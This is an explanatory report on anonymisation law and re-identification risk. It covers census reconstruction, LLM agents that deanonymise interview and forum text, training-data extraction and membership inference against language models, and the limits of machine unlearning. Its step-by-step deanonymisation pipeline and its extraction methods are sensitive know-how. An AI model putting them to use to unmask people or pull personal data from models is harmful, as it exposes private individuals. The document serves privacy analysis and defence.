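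A dataset can be unsafe even when the average risk of re-identification is low. Rocher and colleagues point out that some people are still identifiable at a 5% success rate, and that an attacker may be able to tell who the outliers are. If the distribution has a heavy tail, the number of unique people keeps rising as the population grows, although their share falls.

### Rebuilding records from published tables

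Tables of totals can be combined to reconstruct individual records, although statistical agencies long assumed that such tables were safer than the records themselves. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams et al., 2023) tested this assumption on the Census Bureau's publications, which contained more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau uses. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. Combining a table that gave his race (White), another that gave his sex and age group (male, 25 to 29) and a third that showed he was not Hispanic reveals a full record that no single table contains.

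For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published total as an equation and used a computer to find a set of individual records that satisfied all the equations. Only one set fits the tables for a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama. The only man aged 67 to 69 in that set is White, while 12 of the 16 residents are Black. Someone who knows his name, address, sex and age can look up his race in the reconstruction, whereas they would get it wrong by guessing from the majority.

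The team used 34 sets of tables to reconstruct records for all 308.7 million people. When ages were grouped into bands, only one reconstruction was possible for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider can verify this without any confidential data.

Early results of this work drew strong criticism. The Bureau had said that it could re-identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population, by matching reconstructed records to a file of names. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) replied that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fitted the tables, and that each attached different identities to the records. This cannot be true of the 97 million people whose blocks have only one possible reconstruction.

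Other critics compared the attack with guesswork. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) describes a test by Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, who filled 10,000 imaginary blocks with people of random age and sex. They noted that 78% of Americans belong to the largest racial or ethnic group in their block, so guessing that group is usually right. *Escalation of Commitment* (2024) adds that the Bureau also counted matches between people who were not unique. If ten women in a block are aged 22 to 24 and all are White, any of the ten records will seem to fit any of the ten names. It estimates that close to 80% of the claimed re-identifications were random in this sense.

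Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation matched 57% of its random people, which seemed to show that chance did about as well as the Bureau's attack. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), which defends the Bureau, argues that this figure is only the probability that a random block contains someone of a given age and sex, not a re-identification rate. But the critics' main point still holds for people who resemble their neighbours, since the attack reveals little about them that a guess would not.

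Abowd and colleagues therefore concentrated on people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common in their block, because guessing the most common is always wrong for them. In the exactly reconstructed blocks, 3.4 million such people were also the only ones of their sex and age band in their block. The reconstruction gave the correct race and ethnicity for 95% of them. The rest were wrong partly because the Bureau had swapped some households between areas before making the tables.

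The 179 million figure is thus a poor measure of how many people the tables exposed, while the 3.4 million, about 1% of the population, is solid evidence of a leak. An attacker would still need accurate names, addresses and ages, and only 37% of the commercial data the team bought agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age band. The attack revealed only race and ethnicity, although the researchers argue that the method could extend to adoption or same-sex marriage. For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to adding noise under differential privacy.

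The Cologne hospital could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. A single table of diagnoses by age group may be harmless, but someone could identify individual patients by combining a dozen overlapping tables for one ward.

### How often real attacks succeed

Most of these studies measure what an attacker could do. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) looked instead for attacks in which someone had actually re-identified people in the records. It found fourteen, eleven of them by researchers. The average success rate was 26% overall and 34% for health data, but many of the datasets were small, so the true average for health data could lie between 0% and 74%.

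Only two of the fourteen attacks were on data that met a recognised standard for de-identification, and one of those was on health data. That dataset followed the Safe Harbor rule in US health privacy law, which requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail, including full dates and usually all but the first three digits of the ZIP code. The attackers correctly identified 2 of 15,000 patients, or 0.013%. Neither the governor's record nor the Netflix data would have met the rule, so on this view the famous attacks show what happens to badly protected data.

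That is a fair reading of the governor's case, and it agrees with Golle's figures, in which uniqueness almost disappears without the day and month of birth. It is less convincing for data with many columns, because one test on one dataset cannot show that the rule works in general. El Emam and colleagues called the evidence insufficient to judge de-identification and noted that unpublished attacks could move the average either way, because failed attacks are uninteresting to publish and criminals do not publish theirs. All of them worked as consultants on de-identification, and a 2015 correction added that El Emam had founded a company in the field, Privacy Analytics.

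The legal scholar Paul Ohm argued in 2010 that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous but never both. He also warned that re-identification accumulates, because once someone has linked a name to one dataset, everything in it becomes outside information for attacking the next. The Netflix study makes the same point about a subscriber who later opens an account under a false name, since any films she mentions there could lead back to her.

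In 2014 Arvind Narayanan, one of the Netflix researchers, and the computer scientist Edward Felten criticised the low risk estimates. Any such estimate has to assume what the attacker knows, and the two researchers considered these assumptions arbitrary and often unrealistic. For example, an expert who assumes that attackers know only age, sex and region will find little risk in hospital records, but an insurer that also knows the treatment dates could identify more patients. Narayanan and Felten also argued that a lack of known attacks does not prove that data is safe.

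Two tests on search data released under the Digital Markets Act show that the measured re-identification rate depends heavily on the denominator. *Anonymous in Name Only* filtered six months of Spanish data for people who seemed to be searching for themselves, which left 421,314 records. It ranked these, checked the top 100 by hand and identified about a dozen people. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, the share of submitted identifications that were correct ranged from 0% to 64%, but the testers identified fewer than five people per million of the population. The share of correct identifications shows how far an attacker can trust a match. The rate per million is tiny partly because testers can investigate only a limited number of people, and an automated attack would not have that limit.

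Under the EDPB's draft, a single identifiable patient can make the whole dataset personal data, so the success rate doesn't settle the dataset's legal status by itself, whichever denominator is used. A rate of 0.013% would still re-identify about 13 people in a file of 100,000.

The hospital can keep its records detailed if it controls access so that an attacker has no second dataset to match against them, as with the two analysts on a locked-down system. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that researchers have described no additional re-identification methods for data in settings that admit only approved analysts and prevent them from bringing in other datasets. This finding shows only that no such attacks have been published, so Narayanan and Felten's warning applies here too.

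## Re-identification from text with language models

The attackers who re-identified the governor's hospital record and the Netflix ratings compared data in fixed columns, which a discharge letter does not have. The Cologne hospital can remove every name and address from a letter and still leave a sentence such as "The patient restores church organs and fell from a ladder a week before his choir's tour of Japan."

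Suppose that Cologne has a million residents, half of them male, and that one resident in 20,000 restores organs and one in 50 sings in a choir. If these traits were independent, we would expect 1,000,000 × ½ × 1/20,000 × 1/50 = 0.5 men to do both, so a man who does is probably the patient. Organ restorers may well sing more than other people, in which case there would be a few more such men. The tour narrows the search further, and the choir's website may show who went.

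To anonymise the letter, the hospital would have to check whether each phrase could identify someone when combined with information available elsewhere. Software that masks names does not do this. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran such software on interview transcripts, and it changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a job mentioned together with a project and a period of time.

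The work of re-identifying someone from text used to protect most people. An investigator had to read the text, think of searches, open the results and compare candidates, which could take hours for each person they tried to identify. A language model connected to a search engine can do the same in minutes. Developers call a model that uses tools in this way an agent.

### Guessing an attribute and finding a person

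In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from their online posts with high accuracy. The models used clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but did so at much lower cost.

To identify a writer from inferred attributes, an attacker has to match several of them to one outside record and rule out everyone else who fits. Knowing only that the writer is a nurse in Cologne, for example, leaves thousands of candidates. AutoProfiler, a 2025 system, extracted attributes from posts with 85–92% accuracy, but its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand for the people who wrote the posts.

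Language models make re-identification easier when they infer quasi-identifiers that the text doesn't state. For example, deleting a patient's date of birth from a letter achieves little if the letter also mentions the year he left school, because a model can estimate his age from that year.

### Linking accounts automatically

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the matching as well. Their method has four stages:

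1. Extract: a language model summarises each person's posts as a list of distinctive details, such as town, job and hobbies.
2. Search: another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A computer can then quickly find the closest candidates among many thousands.
3. Compare: a more capable model examines the shortlist and picks the best match.
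4. Calibrate: a model rates how convincing each match is, and the attacker discards those below a chosen level.

The researchers measured precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of findable people the attacker correctly identifies. A stricter cut-off at the last stage raises precision and lowers recall.

The researchers needed people whose accounts they could already connect. In one test, they started from LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people on Hacker News, a technology forum. They chose accounts that linked to their owners' LinkedIn profiles, then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. In another test, they took people who discussed films in both a large Reddit community and a smaller one, and treated each person's posts in the two communities as separate accounts. In the last, they split Reddit users' comment histories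 in two, discarded a year in the middle and tried to match the earlier part to the later one. For comparison, they adapted the Netflix study's method to each test.

| Test | People sought | Candidates | Older method, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 99% precision | Language models, recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
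| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit history split in time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

Recall was low in the film test because the method could use only film reviews, and almost half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

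More candidates make the task harder, but only slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these results:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Every tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers the figure by about nine percentage points. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but the largest pool tested had 89,000.

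They also gave an agent with web access the edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users and asked for their real identities. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and cost $1 to $4 per profile. It identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for comments on their CVs. Many of the 36 wrote only about general software topics and never mentioned an employer or a project.

### Interviews, court cases and clinical notes

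In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals described how they used AI, with some identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and linked six of them to specific publications. Some of these publications were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify 33 scientists from the interviews and judged that their agent had identified nine. Both counts depend on the researchers' own checks, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants.

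Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the publication of their transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But its interviewer had told the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could easily have agreed to publication without expecting anyone to work out their name.

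Wen and Li searched for all 1,250 participants and found 43 (3.4%), counting a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. To measure accuracy, they then generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. The five best model set-ups identified 47–48% of these people. On average across all the models, 51% of professors and 6% of actors were identified with high confidence. A professor's publications and employer are easy to find and usually point to one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

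*Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) used a weaker measure for court cases and clinical notes, whether the right person was among a model's ten best guesses. This happened for 28% of masked court cases, with 127 candidates, and 57% of masked clinical notes, with 85 candidates. Random guessing would achieve 8% and 12%. The figures rose to as much as 37% and 81% when another model first filled in the masked passages using background documents, even when those did not include the original document. However, the clinical notes were synthetic and may have contained accidental clues that real notes lack.

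A 2024 study by Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia text. Models have improved a great deal since, so that result may no longer hold.

Writing style can also identify an author, even when the text contains no biographical clues. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference and gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The journalist 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, reports that the five models tested on the reviews scored between 5% and 55%, and that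 Fable 5.2 did equally well on 398 private reviews from other conferences.

Accuracy depended on how much of the author's writing was in the model's training data, so the method is mainly a risk to people who publish a lot. A discharge letter is in the doctor's style, so the method would be more likely to identify the doctor than the patient, although it could identify a patient whose own emails are in the file.

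### Whether the results apply to ordinary people

The people in these tests were easier to re-identify than most. Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn profiles are not trying to hide their identity, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than a person's public and secret accounts would. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should still be similar for ordinary users, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes about them.

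This is only partly reassuring for the attacker, since precision also depends on how many of the people sought are among the candidates at all. If that share is π, then:

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here R is recall, M is the share of findable people for whom the attacker names the wrong person, and F is the share of unfindable people for whom the attacker names anyone. If R is 50%, M is zero, F is 1% and 100 of 10,000 people are findable, the attacker names 50 people correctly and 99 incorrectly, a precision of 34%.

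An attacker can respond by accepting only the most convincing matches. Lermen and colleagues calculated that a simpler version of their method would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 were findable. But this requires an error rate F of no more than about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 people who had no match, which is far too few to establish a rate that low.

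Another objection is that the models may have memorised the accounts during training. Memory does play a part, since three of the models that Wen and Li tested identified 15–28% of the artificial interviews without searching the web. But it makes no difference to the people identified whether a model finds them through a search engine or its training data.

Wen and Li chose people with a public presence for the artificial interviews, so the 47–48% from those interviews is not an estimate for the whole population either. Their 3.4% for the real interviews is closer to an ordinary participant's risk. That figure may be too low today because they used a small model and counted only consistent matches.

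### Rewriting text as a defence

Language models can also make text less specific. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes AURA, a system that uses a search agent to find details in an interview that could identify the speaker. A language model then masks the passages containing those details and writes several vaguer replacements, and AURA selects the version that reveals least.

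They tested it on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. To measure how much meaning was lost, they checked how many connections between a speaker's background and what the speaker said could still be recovered from the rewritten text. The table shows the results against the attacker with the highest average success rate.

| Treatment | Interviews re-identified, of 53 | Connections kept |
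|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with minimal instructions | 18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier system that rewrites repeatedly | 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, best-preserving version | 7 | 76.1% |
| Random word replacement under differential privacy, least noise | 10 | 59.3% |
| Random word replacement under differential privacy, most noise | 0 | 0.0% |

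AURA offers the best compromise here, but it loses about a quarter of the connections and still leaves seven people identifiable. The only treatment that protected everyone destroyed all the information the researchers had tried to preserve. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) also found in *RAT-Bench* that even the best anonymisation tools are far from perfect, especially when indirect details identify someone or names appear in unusual forms.

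Wen and Li also tried replacing identifying details with plausible false ones. On 143 artificial interviews that at least one model had previously identified, this cut the average success rate from 75% to 34%. Several models flagged the contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors. Instructing the models to protect privacy reduced the rate to 22%, but an attacker would omit the instruction.

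The hospital could change "restores church organs" to "works with his hands" without much harm to its readmission model. It could not falsify treatments or dates, and it would have to check that the rewriting had not changed them by accident.

### How AI changes the legal test over time

AI reduces the time and cost of identifying people, which are both factors in the GDPR's test of identifiability. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 letters without names and an investigator needs three hours for each. That would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. At $1 to $4 per letter, an agent could attempt all of them for $10,000 to $40,000, and many copies of it could work at once.

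The EDPB draws the same conclusion in its draft guidelines. It expects AI to reduce the time needed to gather and combine information from scattered public sources, which may significantly widen the "means reasonably likely to be used". Faster searching, however, does not help when the necessary information is unavailable. A letter about a routine operation may match nothing online, while one about an accident covered by a local newspaper may identify the patient.

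An attacker must also be able to tell which answers to trust. In the EDPB's example, a technique that correctly infers one employee's salary but gives no indication of whose does not count as effective. Language models often do indicate which answers to trust. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that six of the models had marked as high-confidence, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could therefore fail with nearly every letter and still know which few attempts had worked, and under the draft one identifiable patient is enough.

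As models improve, anonymous data can become personal again, and under the EDPB's draft the controller is then accountable for processing it. With web search, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the people in the 143 artificial interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%. The outside information available for matching also changes. Li could not match one scientist whose project was apparently still under review, but expected a match to become easier once the paper was published.

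Refusals by commercial chatbots are a weak safeguard, because two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used models that anyone can download and run without the provider's controls. In the blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen considers restricting access to data the most effective short-term measure for online platforms. The hospital can do the same by keeping its letters, like its detailed records, inside a closed system. If it published them, it could not recall the copies when a better model came out.

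## Whether a trained model contains personal data

The Cologne hospital could keep its letters inside a closed system, train a model on them there and share only the finished model. The model file would contain numerical parameters and none of the letters. If those parameters are personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis to store and share them, and patients have rights over them. Otherwise, the GDPR applies to the training and to later prompts and outputs, but not to the file.

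### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

Training mainly captures patterns that many examples share, and later examples largely overwrite details that occur only once. If someone can still recover particular examples from the finished model, it has memorised them.

In an extraction attack, someone gets the model to output text from its training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and works out whether the developer trained on it. Membership inference reveals no new text, but membership alone can be sensitive. If a developer trained only on the records of patients at an HIV clinic, anyone who learns that Stefan Ahlers's record was included also learns his diagnosis.

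Repetition greatly increases memorisation. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models produced a passage about a thousand times as often when it appeared ten times in the training data as when it appeared once. Larger models also memorise more, and unusual examples are more likely to be memorised because no general pattern predicts them. In the hospital's letters, the most repeated personal details are probably the doctors' names and telephone numbers, followed by the details of patients who return often.

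### How much fits into a model

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured models' storage capacity by training them on random data. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that such estimates range from 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

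At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3, a model of that size, on about 15 trillion word fragments. That leaves roughly 0.002 bits per fragment, so the model cannot have stored more than a tiny part of its training text.

That part could still include many people. It takes about 26 bits to identify one person among the 84 million in Germany, and another 13 to pick one of 8,192 diagnoses. A capacity of 28.8 billion bits could hold more than 700 million such entries. A model with this capacity therefore cannot contain a complete copy of its training data, but it could retain facts about particular people.

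### What researchers have extracted

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 that looked memorised. Of these, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data. Among those 604, 46 included people's names in text other than news stories, and 32 included contact details for people or businesses.

Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that the same problem affected ChatGPT, although OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant and not to recite text. They obtained more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data for about $200. 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

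Later models can reproduce far longer texts. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported recovering 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without circumventing its safeguards. The internet contains many copies and quotations of that book, so the result is weak evidence that a model would reproduce a letter that occurs only once in its training data.

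### Membership inference on large models

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks. The attacker uses many reference models, only some of which were trained on a given text, and checks which group the target model resembles in how well it predicts that text. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models.

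The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside it. Random guessing achieves 0.5 and a perfect attack achieves 1.

| Parameters | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass through the data | 0.699 |
| 1,018 million | One pass through the data | 0.553 |
| 44 million | One pass through the data | 0.620 |
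| 44 million | Two passes through half the data | 0.744 |

No model reached 0.7 with typical training. A second pass made the attack noticeably more successful, even though total training stayed the same.

Attacks that need no reference models take less computation but do worse. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several of them on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than chance. Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they had compared training data with newer text, so an attack could succeed by detecting the difference in date. *CheckMIABench* avoided this by testing models partway through training and comparing texts already used in training with texts not yet used.

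These averages suggest that the risk is low for most people in a very large dataset, but a few whose records stand out may still be exposed, as *CheckMIABench* acknowledges. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the success of membership inference and that of extraction, so a developer who has tested a model against only one of these attacks cannot assume that the other would fail.

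### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's letters. Developers often train the model on this dataset several times, which increases the risk of memorisation.

Developers can save effort by leaving a model's original parameters alone and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored at least 2 bits of random text per adapter parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 20 million bits. If a hospital discharge letter has 2,000 characters and each takes about one bit after good compression, this is enough for 10,000 such letters. Ordinary training would not fill an adapter so efficiently, but an adapter's small size does not by itself protect patients.

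In 2023 Nils Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned language models on court cases, emails and health-related reviews, and recovered personal details from the models. Even a form of differential privacy that protects individual sentences left about 3% of the details exposed. In 2025 Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues found that adding some people's details to the training data could increase the memorisation of other people's by up to about 7.5 times, and that removing some could cause a model to memorise other details it had not memorised before.

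### The Hamburg argument

The best-known case for treating every language model as free of personal data is HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority. It runs as follows:

1. Before training, software cuts text into fragments. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and no fragment contains information about her.
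2. The parameters record relationships between fragments, for example that "ller" often follows "Mü". They reflect general patterns, and nobody can reconstruct the whole training dataset from them.
3. In the CJEU's cases, personal data had a targeted link to a person or their property, as an IP address, an exam answer or a vehicle identification number does.
4. Neither the fragments nor their relationships have such a link. They do not relate to anyone, so it makes no difference what means of identification the holder has.

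On this view, training a model and using it to generate personal information both count as processing personal data, but storing the model does not. The authority compares its position with the Danish authority's, which likened a model to a statistical report.

HmbBfDI concedes that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but doubts that this changes the legal result. An output may match the training data by coincidence. Extracting training data usually takes a deliberate attack, which requires expertise and money and may be illegal. The attacker also needs the training data to verify the result. Such an attack might therefore not be a means reasonably likely to be used.

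The first premise would also mean that an ordinary text file could not contain personal data. Such a file stores "Ahlers" as six numbers, one per letter. None of them relates to him individually, but the sequence does. The test is whether someone can get the information back out. The second premise is true of the whole dataset, but one person's details are enough to make data personal.

The argument that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort was already weak in 2024. Nasr and colleagues had spent about $200 on their attack and checked the results against public web pages, without access to OpenAI's training data. No attack is needed for well-known people, because a chatbot can answer questions about a politician's birthday or career without searching the web.

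The point about coincidence is stronger. If a model completes a sentence about a 75-year-old patient with "high blood pressure", it may only be predicting a common illness. A long word-for-word match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but for a short fact, the output alone cannot show whether the model is drawing on the patient's records. One would have to check whether a model trained without those records gives the same answer.

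Other German authorities have taken a different view. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, the state's regulator considers that a person may be identifiable from numbers that encode data, so providers must assess whether outsiders can obtain personal data as output. When opening a consultation on AI models, the federal commissioner (BfDI, 2025) said that such models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

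### The EDPB's test

The EDPB issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) after the Irish data protection authority asked for a common European position. The Board reasoned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The parameters may look nothing like the original text, but information can relate to a person even when only software can read it. If someone can obtain that information with means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous. Research shows that this is possible for some models, so each model needs its own assessment.

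A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone extracts that person's data directly from the parameters;
- that someone obtains it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

Some models contain personal data by design, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice. For other models, the assessment depends partly on who can access them. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than a published one, which anyone can attack in ways the developer cannot foresee.

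The EDPB wants to see how the developer chose and filtered the data, whether training included safeguards such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks in testing. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documentation does not convince a supervisory authority that the developer took effective measures, the authority may find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if it has not extracted anyone's data from the model.

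The Opinion gives no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood, and its wording is inconsistent. One passage requires that no output relate to anyone in the training data, which is stricter than requiring the likelihood to be insignificant. The Opinion also relies on the 2014 criteria for anonymity and predates EDPS v SRB, so it does not explain how to treat a model that one holder can exploit and another cannot.

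The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation compares AI models and synthetic data to aggregate statistics, because both represent correlations between records rather than the records themselves. A model fails the draft's No Inference criterion if someone can prompt it with what they know about a person and learn something new that depends on that person's data. The criterion disregards guesses from general knowledge, which accommodates Hamburg's point about coincidence, but it does not exempt models altogether.

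Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued in 2018 that a model vulnerable to such attacks could count as personal data. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm Vischer, proposes assessing a model from the perspective of the people who write the prompts and those who see the output. This approach fits the relative view of identifiability and works for a chatbot on a company's servers, but it is too narrow for a model that people can download, because they can also examine and retrain its parameters.

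### Song lyrics in a model

A German court has considered whether models contain their training texts, although under copyright law. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued OpenAI over nine German songs. The judgment of the Munich Regional Court, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers switched off web search, asked ChatGPT simple questions such as what the lyrics of a song were, and received recognisable versions of the lyrics.

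OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset. The judges found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the model to have produced them by chance. They held that the lyrics were in the parameters and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even if the lyrics were stored only as probabilities and nobody could identify which parameters stored them. They compared this to an MP3 file, which discards part of the music, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters the information about an image.

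The factual findings of the LG München I undermine Hamburg's second premise and one of its practical arguments. The court recorded that researchers can tell whether an output is memorised, even without the training data, by combining measures such as the probability the model assigns to the text.

The legal conclusion does not transfer directly to the GDPR, because the GDPR's test of identifiability depends on effort. For copyright, the judges considered it irrelevant how hard it is to make the lyrics perceptible. They also noted that a model is more likely to output a text that occurred many times in its training data. Most patients' letters, unlike famous lyrics, are not repeated in this way.

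The decision is under appeal, and legal scholars disagree about it (Förster, 2026). Hofmann finds the reasoning on memorisation essentially convincing, but Peukert objects that parameters do not represent any particular work. The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in LG München I (2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges again found memorisation in the model, which contradicts an English ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI.

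### Two models at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's readmission model is a formula with a constant and 20 weights, one for each attribute. It adds the constant to the weights that apply to a patient and converts the sum into a probability. If each of the 21 numbers takes 32 bits, the whole model takes 672 bits, which is about 0.07 bits per patient for 10,000 patients and too little to contain their records.

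It can still reveal something about one of them. Suppose only Stefan Ahlers has a certain rare condition, and the condition has its own weight, *w*. Developers usually add a penalty λ that keeps weights small. Training then settles where:

λ*w* = *y* − *p*

Here *y* is 1 if Ahlers returned within thirty days and 0 if he did not, and *p* is the model's predicted probability that he would. Since *p* lies between 0 and 1, *w* is positive if he returned and negative if he did not. Anyone who knows that he was the only patient with the condition can tell from the sign of *w* whether he returned.

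The hospital can prevent this by merging rare conditions until each weight reflects hundreds of patients. The model would then probably be anonymous even if the hospital published it. The EDPB considers averages less exposed than individual records, depending on how much data goes into them. Some small models still contain personal data. A "nearest-neighbour" model, for example, has to contain patient records because it predicts by looking up the most similar past patients.

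A chatbot that the hospital fine-tunes on its 10,000 letters is a much harder case. Training may pass over the letters several times, and removing names would miss some of them and leave many identifying phrases. The hospital's staff have the original records, so they could verify an extracted passage, which removes Hamburg's objection on that point.

The hospital could add letters about invented patients to the training data and then try to extract their details from the chatbot. If it succeeds, real patients' details can probably be extracted too. If it fails, other methods might still work. Until it has stronger evidence, the hospital should treat the fine-tuned chatbot as personal data and not share it with another hospital as an anonymous product. On Hamburg's view, the hospital could share the file, and the GDPR would apply again only when someone used it to process personal data.

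### Access, correction and erasure

If a model contains personal data, people can ask what it holds about them. The developer can search the training data for a name, but cannot search the parameters this way. The developer could prompt the model and report its answers, but some would be invented, and the prompts might miss data that different ones would reveal.

Correction raises a similar problem because each parameter affects many outputs. *Generative AI and data protection* describes an April 2024 complaint by the organisation noyb about incorrect information that ChatGPT gave about a person. According to the complaint, OpenAI neither corrected the information nor answered a request to disclose what data it was processing. In Hamburg's view, the person could still demand correction or erasure, but only of inputs and outputs.

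The right to erasure applies when, for example, someone withdraws the consent that the processing relied on, or the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include research that erasure would seriously impair. The hospital's duty to keep Ahlers's treatment record for ten years does not extend to a chatbot trained on it.

### Retraining and machine unlearning

The most reliable way to erase a person's data from a model is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model. For the readmission model, this might take minutes. For the fine-tuned chatbot, the hospital could discard the adapter and train a new one without the patient's letters. The developer of a large language model cannot retrain the whole model after every erasure request.

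In 2019, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the developer divides the data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. With ten groups, one erasure request requires retraining only one model on a tenth of the data. The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate, because ten requests from random people affect 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, groups on average. Another drawback is that each model learns from less data.

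Machine unlearning usually means adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Developers typically train the model to make the unwanted text less likely while preserving its other abilities. In 2024 Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. Most methods made the models reproduce less of the text, but only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data.

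Two other experiments suggest that much of the information remains. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on the others, which were independent of the first. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. If unlearning had removed those other facts, the retraining could not have brought them back.

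Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) rounded the parameters of unlearned models to four bits each, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often cancelled the change.

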